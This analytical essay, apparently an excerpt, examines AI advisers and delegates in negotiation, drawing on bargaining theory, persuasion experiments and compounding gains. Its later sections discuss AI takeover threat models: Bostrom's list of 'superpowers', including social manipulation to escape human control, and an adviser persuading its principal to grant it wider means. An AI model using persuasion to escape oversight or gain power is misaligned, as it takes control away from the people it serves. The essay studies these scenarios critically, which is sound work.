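AI-assisted trades were about as common and as valuable in the delegate games as in the adviser games. Nearly 90 percent of the extra gain in the delegate games came from trades that people proposed without help. They may have copied the delegate's bolder offers, though similar offers in the adviser games had no such effect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that good players may have been more likely to do without the delegate. Some of the difference could also be luck.

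Another reason to doubt that the delegate is worth as much as 0.084 is that when the model played all three seats in a simulation, it scored 0.595, only 0.058 more than groups of people. It would be surprising if using the model for about half of the proposals improved the result more than using it for everything.

The experiment also put the adviser at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten of those to respond, which left less time to consider its suggestion. Nobody had told the players that the model was better at the game than people, so they had little reason to defer to it. Google chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model, for its speed, and it was the weakest buyer in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. Players might have followed a clearly superhuman adviser more closely, and had more to lose by ignoring it.

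The main result is about the group's total gain, not whether delegating gets one person a better deal at the others' expense. In the delegate games, people who never used the delegate for proposals gained slightly more than those who did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people waste advice, and we can learn little from it about how much an adviser could help one side against another.

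### What a delegate can commit to

A delegate can be unable to accept a bad offer, which is something no adviser can achieve, however closely the principal follows the advice.

Suppose the machine's buyer can make one final offer. If the owner negotiates for herself, he offers slightly more than 60, and she accepts. Now suppose she sends a delegate that can't accept less than 95. If the buyer can see this instruction and knows she can't change it, he offers 95. She gains almost 35 from the instruction, and the delegate needs no skill. Schelling's example of a buyer's agent who has no authority to go above a fixed price relies on the same principle.

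An adviser could tell the owner to refuse anything below 95, and she could show the buyer this advice. He would still offer 61, because the decision is hers and she would rather gain 1 than nothing. To make her refusal credible, she would need a separate commitment, such as a penalty for selling below 95.

The delegate loses this advantage if its instructions are secret, a problem the economist Michael Katz studied in 1991. The buyer chooses his offer without seeing the instructions, so a strict instruction can't make him offer more. It can only make the delegate reject an offer the owner would have gladly accepted, so she can't do better than to let the delegate accept anything above 60. The buyer can work this out, so he offers 61 again. If she tells him that the delegate's minimum is 95, he has no more reason to believe her than if she had called it her own.

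An AI delegate makes it easier to show the buyer exactly what its instructions are. But the owner can rewrite them in seconds, or switch the delegate off and phone the buyer herself. The commitment works only if the buyer believes she can't do either. A human agent with a signed contract might be more convincing than a program she controls.

*Project Deal* offers some indirect evidence about secret instructions. Some employees told Claude to bargain aggressively, but the other side's agent couldn't see that instruction. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, nearly all of it because they had opened with higher asking prices. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the instruction had no significant effect on selling prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

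This fits the theory, but secret instructions can still change how well a delegate bargains. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for the same small model, GPT-4o mini, which then played about 120,000 negotiations. Agents whose instructions emphasized warmth reached more deals, but in those deals they claimed less of the value, while dominant agents claimed more. The wishes of Anthropic's employees may have made so little difference because each employee had an interview of less than ten minutes, while the competitors had practice rounds and several days to test their instructions.

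Liang and Xu's experiment is the closest test of visible instructions, because both sides knew the discount factor in each delegate's prompt. A principal can give a delegate a discount factor that differs from the principal's own. By Rubinstein's formula, a seller who makes the first offer to a buyer with a factor of 0.9 gets 27 percent of the surplus if her factor is 0.7, but 53 percent if it is 0.9. An impatient seller would therefore like to send a patient delegate.

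When the seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best on average if their prompt gave it as 0.9, even after accounting for the seller's losses from the extra delay. For buyers, the best setting varied from model to model.

In the experiment, though, the other side had no reason to doubt the number. Buyers in a real market would want proof that a delegate was patient, just as they would want proof of a rival offer. Liang and Xu also changed the setting for only one side at a time. If both principals sent very patient delegates, neither would gain an advantage, and they might lose money by taking longer to agree.

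Delegates also make mistakes that their principals could have prevented. In *Project Deal*, Claude bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would presumably have turned it down if Claude had asked him. A principal who only takes advice can reject a bad deal, but that same freedom stops them from committing. Whether a delegate is worth using therefore depends on how often it makes such mistakes and how much there is to gain from commitment.

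### When advice gets in the way of a settlement

Advice can also stop people from making a deal that would have been good for them. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers complain that clients who use AI have unrealistic expectations about their claims. They also say AI introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law and makes clients second-guess their lawyers more often.

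Bad advice of this kind raises the client's reservation price. Suppose a court would award the client $50,000 on average, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The client should accept any settlement above $40,000, and the defendant should pay up to $60,000. If an AI convinces the client that the claim is worth $75,000, the client will refuse anything below $65,000, and the ZOPA disappears. The client then goes to trial and ends up with $40,000 on average, instead of settling for about $50,000.

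Two countries that are both too confident of winning a war can fail to reach a deal in the same way. A more persuasive adviser makes the problem worse, unless its estimates are also accurate.

The lawyers' complaints aren't strong evidence that this happens often. Clients overestimated their claims long before they could ask an AI, and lawyers have their own reasons to dislike being second-guessed. The client may sometimes be right to hold out, if the lawyer is the one who wants to settle quickly. A good adviser could also lower a client's expectations and make a settlement possible. But in a lawsuit, unlike the chip game, a client who follows the advice too closely can end up worse off than one who ignores it.

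## How far could a superhuman adviser take its principal?

The AI in those lawsuits did harm because it was wrong about what the claim was worth. Suppose instead that the machine's owner has an adviser that is far better than any human at strategy and honestly tries to help her. It can study everything she shows it but can only give her advice. She does all the speaking, signing and acting.

Without the adviser she would sell for 80, the even split, and gain 20. The table shows how it could improve on that.

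| Source of gain | What the adviser supplies | What it can't supply | Extra gain for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share | A good guess at the buyer's limit, and well-timed offers | The buyer's consent | At most 20 |
| Rescued deals | Another offer when talks stall | A buyer who is still listening | 5 on average, if a quarter of sales would otherwise fail |
| Joint gains | Ideas such as including installation | A crew to do the work | 3.5, if they split the gain evenly |
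| Better alternatives | Whom to call, and in what order | Somebody else who wants the machine | 10 from a dealer who offers 90 |
| Commitments | The right price and penalty | Money that she really stands to lose | 15 from a commitment to 95 |

We can't add these figures up, because a commitment to 95 and a clever series of offers are two ways of capturing the same 20. With installation included, the whole surplus is 47, so the most the owner could get from this buyer is 27 more than she gets now, which would leave him with nothing.

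A different buyer could be worth more than that. If the adviser thinks of a firm that would pay up to 150, an even split with that firm gives the owner 105, which is 25 more than she was going to get, and she needs no special negotiating skill. This works only if such a firm exists and the owner contacts it.

The adviser also can't rescue every deal, because some worthwhile sales may be bound to fail as long as both limits stay secret.

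### If the buyer has an adviser too

A buyer who is as patient as the owner can get a price of about 80 by refusing worse offers and waiting. If he pays 95, he has made a mistake that costs him about 15. He may have believed a bluff about a dealer, or overestimated how long the owner could hold out. An equally good adviser on his side would correct the mistake, and the price would return to about 80.

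Her adviser would still be useful if she were a poor negotiator. If she would have sold for 72 on her own, it can get her the other 8 even when the buyer has excellent advice, because she would have lost it through her own mistake.

*NegotiationGym* (Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues, 2025) tested coaching on AI agents haggling over a laptop. After each negotiation, an AI coach read the transcript and gave the agent one new piece of advice for the next. Each side did best when only it had a coach and worst when only the other side did, though being the only one coached barely helped the seller. When both had a coach, their results evened out.

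When the researchers allowed only ten turns, some negotiations in every version ended without a deal. Coaching the seller alone left the most money unclaimed, and coaching both sides led to the fewest failures. Each version had only 20 negotiations, all with the same older model, so some of this could be luck. Still, we would expect this pattern if advising both sides cancels out their gains in share but still helps them reach agreement.

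Giving both sides equally good advisers wouldn't give them equal bargaining power. If the buyer can wait and the owner can't, two perfect advisers will both tell their principals so, and the price will fall. Good advice for everyone would probably make alternatives and patience matter more than they do now, because people currently fail to use much of their bargaining power.

### Speaking through a person

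The owner also has to carry out the advice, and in the chip-trading game Zhu and colleagues found little benefit from an adviser.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had picked the questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

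The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they did 1.0 point better, which could easily be chance, and were still 4.1 points behind.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write human-length replies at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was.

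If the AI's advantage came mostly from how much it said, an owner who repeats an adviser's lines across a table can't use it. This is only indirect evidence about a superhuman adviser, because the debaters were coached beforehand, had no help during the conversation, and weren't bargaining over a price. A much better adviser might also find the one sentence that matters to a particular buyer, and the owner could say it as quickly as any other. In a negotiation by letter or email, the owner could send what the adviser wrote.

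The owner, however, reads her adviser's arguments at full length and full speed, so she is more exposed to its persuasion than the buyer is. That does no harm as long as the adviser is honest and right, but she may be unable to tell whether it is.

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) distinguishes an "AI advisor" from an "AI CEO". The advisor recommends a decision, such as selling at a loss, and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. The CEO follows a long-term strategy that has no short explanation, so people have to keep following it on blind trust. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess program that gives up its queen because of millions of possible continuations.

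An owner who acts only on explanations she understands will miss any strategy of that second kind. If she follows advice she doesn't understand, she still signs the contracts but is no longer much of a check on the adviser.

### Small gains that add up

A few thousand dollars on one machine may not sound like much, but the owner can reinvest it. Suppose an actor's deals in each round produce a surplus worth 10 percent of its resources, and it reinvests its share. With half of the surplus it grows by 5 percent a round, and with three quarters it grows by 7.5 percent. Over 30 rounds,

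1.05³⁰ = 4.3 and 1.075³⁰ = 8.8

so the better negotiator ends up with twice as much. If skill raised the share only to between 55 and 60 percent, a more likely gain for a good human negotiator, the actor would grow 5.0-fold to 5.7-fold.

Even if the adviser took the entire surplus, growth would be only 10 percent a round, or 17.4-fold in all. An adviser that found twice as many equally good deals, and got an ordinary half of each, would achieve the same growth. There is no obvious limit on how many deals an adviser can think of, so over a long period finding deals is a more worrying ability than bargaining. But the principal has to attend the meetings and sign the contracts, which limits how many of those deals can be made.

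An actor can double its resources and still be far from dominating everyone else. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the world's resources and each round gets three quarters of a surplus worth 10 percent of what it owns, while everyone else keeps growing by 5 percent a round. It would need about 290 rounds to own half of everything. That would take about 290 years at one round a year, or less than six years at one round a week, although hardly any business could find deals with that large a surplus every week.

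The example also assumes that people keep accepting a quarter of the surplus. Anyone who can get half from somebody else will leave, so the actor needs a steady supply of partners who have no good alternative or don't know they have one. To keep growing at the same rate, it also needs bigger and bigger deals, and there are fewer of those.

Even so, the ceiling in the table applies to one sale from a fixed position, and it is less restrictive over several sales because gains compound. The money from a good sale lets the owner wait longer for the next one, and a buyer she found this year may be her alternative next year. The adviser's skill has then strengthened her position, and she would keep that advantage even if she lost the adviser.

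### Finding allies

Advice can also help a principal choose allies. Suppose three partners divide 100 by majority vote. If each pair is equally likely to team up and split the money evenly, each partner can expect about 33. A partner whose adviser always got her into the winning pair would get 50.

The third partner won't just accept this. He can offer her ally 60 instead of 50 and keep 40 for himself instead of getting nothing. She can then make an offer to one of them, and so on. A better offer can undo any division unless two of them can bind themselves first. And once the others notice that she is always on the winning side, they have a reason to team up before she approaches either of them.

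A superhuman adviser would have a bigger advantage in a negotiation with many parties. Twenty parties can form more than a million coalitions, and no human can keep track of what each would accept. The officials behind the Single European Act had a similar advantage over national ministries. But the adviser's principal would have to make promises to many parties and then keep them.

### Changing what the other side wants

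Everything so far takes the buyer's limit as given. If the owner convinces him that the machine is worth 140 to him, the even split rises from 80 to 100, and she can get more than 100 without finding another buyer. Bargaining models usually leave out this kind of persuasion, so a persuasive enough adviser could get a higher price than they allow.

In the AI persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would give up money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. A donation is better evidence than a change of opinion, but a pound is very little money and many people like giving to charity.

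Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, had already made that objection to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events are already proving this wrong. It cites suicides linked to conversations with chatbots and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details, usually beat humans in debates. The prediction is still open. The suicides are a serious warning about vulnerable people, but they don't show whether an adviser could talk a finance director into overpaying.

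Persuasion also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no effect on a new decision to donate. This wouldn't matter to an owner who has already been paid, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needs an ally to stay loyal for years or a buyer to come back.

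Future systems may be more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, so a thousandfold increase would add only 5 or 6 points. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) expects more of the improvement to come from prompting and from the training developers do after a model's initial training. It also raises the possibility of a psychological limit on how far anyone can be persuaded, though nobody knows whether that limit exists or where it is.

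### Ways to resist

The buyer can refuse to deal with an owner whose advice is too good. Suppose he thinks the machine is worth 100 to him but suspects that the owner has talked him into that figure and that it is really worth 65. At a price of 80, he gains 20 if he is right about the machine and loses 15 if he has been fooled, so he should walk away if he thinks the chance that he has been fooled is more than 57 percent. At a price of 95, he gains only 5 if he is right and loses 30 if he has been fooled, so he should walk away if that chance is more than 14 percent. A reputation for superhuman persuasion therefore makes the highest prices the hardest to get.

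Whole markets might react in the same way. In *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book about superhuman AI, one participant worries about an AI that gets very rich by trading shares. Another replies that the world would shut the stock markets, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper, before letting one trader become so dominant.

That reply assumes people would notice in time. An AI that only gives advice is easy to hide, since the other side hears only a human voice. Refusing can also hurt the side that refuses. The buyer who walks away from an honest offer of 80 loses 20, and a country can't easily refuse to deal with the only supplier of a vaccine it needs.

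Formal rules leave less room for cleverness. If a buyer in an auction with rising bids knows what the item is worth to him, no adviser can improve on the strategy of staying in until the price reaches that value. Courts and public purchasing rules also limit what people can gain by persuasion. But an adviser can help its principal lobby for favorable rules. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects politicians and their staff to be among the most important early users of advanced AI, and mentions a survey in which 51 percent of government employees said they used AI at least several times a week.

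Rival advisers are the most direct defense, though they may shift power to whoever supplies them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same few AI companies, those companies can influence the result by deciding what their models will argue for.

Some steps will also take time however good the advice is. Parliaments have to ratify treaties, and a firm that wants a better alternative to its supplier may need years to build a factory.

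### How much power comes from strategy?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humanity's fate could depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The reading group's summary lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control. Two are strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation, to win support and escape human control. The others are improving its own intelligence, hacking, developing technology and making money.

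An AI has a superpower, in Bostrom's sense, only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An adviser that is better than every individual human might not qualify. Bostrom's scenario also gives the AI other ways to act, such as stealing hardware or building weapons, which an adviser lacks unless it can persuade its principal to provide them. But he treats persuasion as a way to escape this kind of restriction, so an AI that can only talk at first might later gain other ways to act.

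The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group also quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse.

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass humans in many fields, but they expect little benefit from very long-range strategy. They compare predicting the future of companies and countries to forecasting the weather, where sophisticated models do much better than simple ones over a few days but lose their advantage over longer periods. They also doubt that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, and give the example of how hard it is for a person to take a bone from a dog.

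The dog is a poor comparison for a buyer who can read a contract. Barak and Edelman's data on leaders are weak evidence too. In Swedish army tests, future doctors scored an average of 7.4, against 6.7 for future heads of large companies and 6.4 for members of parliament. They conclude that leadership depends less on processing information. But companies choose their leaders for many other qualities, and differences between humans may be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. A leader can also benefit from the intelligence of cleverer people by hiring them.

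Their stronger argument is that a strategic AI would compete with humans who have AI tools of their own. This is the case of the buyer with an equally good adviser, and the gain in share stays small as long as the tools are about equally good.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, and they distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 follow-up, they write that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An adviser is one example, since more intelligence wouldn't give it the right to sign a contract.

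*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that "human plus AI" wins by definition, because any improvement in the AI also improves the team. Around 2013, human partners stopped adding anything to the best chess programs. The owner might likewise add nothing to the strategy, but she would still provide the machine and the authority to sell it, which no chess player has to do.

The two sides also disagree about prediction, which any strategist needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already close to the limit in forecasting world events, because so much of what happens is random. The AI Futures Project agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason to place it at the human level, since better people and better tools have repeatedly beaten earlier records. Humans took the first two places in a recent Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, and an AI came third, according to the 2026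 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

A second post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), roughly estimates how much better the best possible AI could forecast. When a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that then happens, the AI would on average have given it between 54 and 62 percent.

That improvement is worth more than it looks. A forecaster whose odds are accurate, and who says 64 percent half the time and 36 percent the other half, gives the true outcome an average probability of 54 percent. But someone who always bet on the side the forecaster rated likelier would win 64 percent of the time instead of 50. At the top of the estimated range, the same calculation gives about 74 percent. This could help a principal a lot over hundreds of big decisions, but it would make little difference to someone selling one machine.

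How far an adviser could take its principal therefore depends heavily on who the principal is. Kapoor argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to have power in the real world. A president or the head of a large company makes such choices every day, and can act on much advice that would be useless to someone who merely owns a machine.
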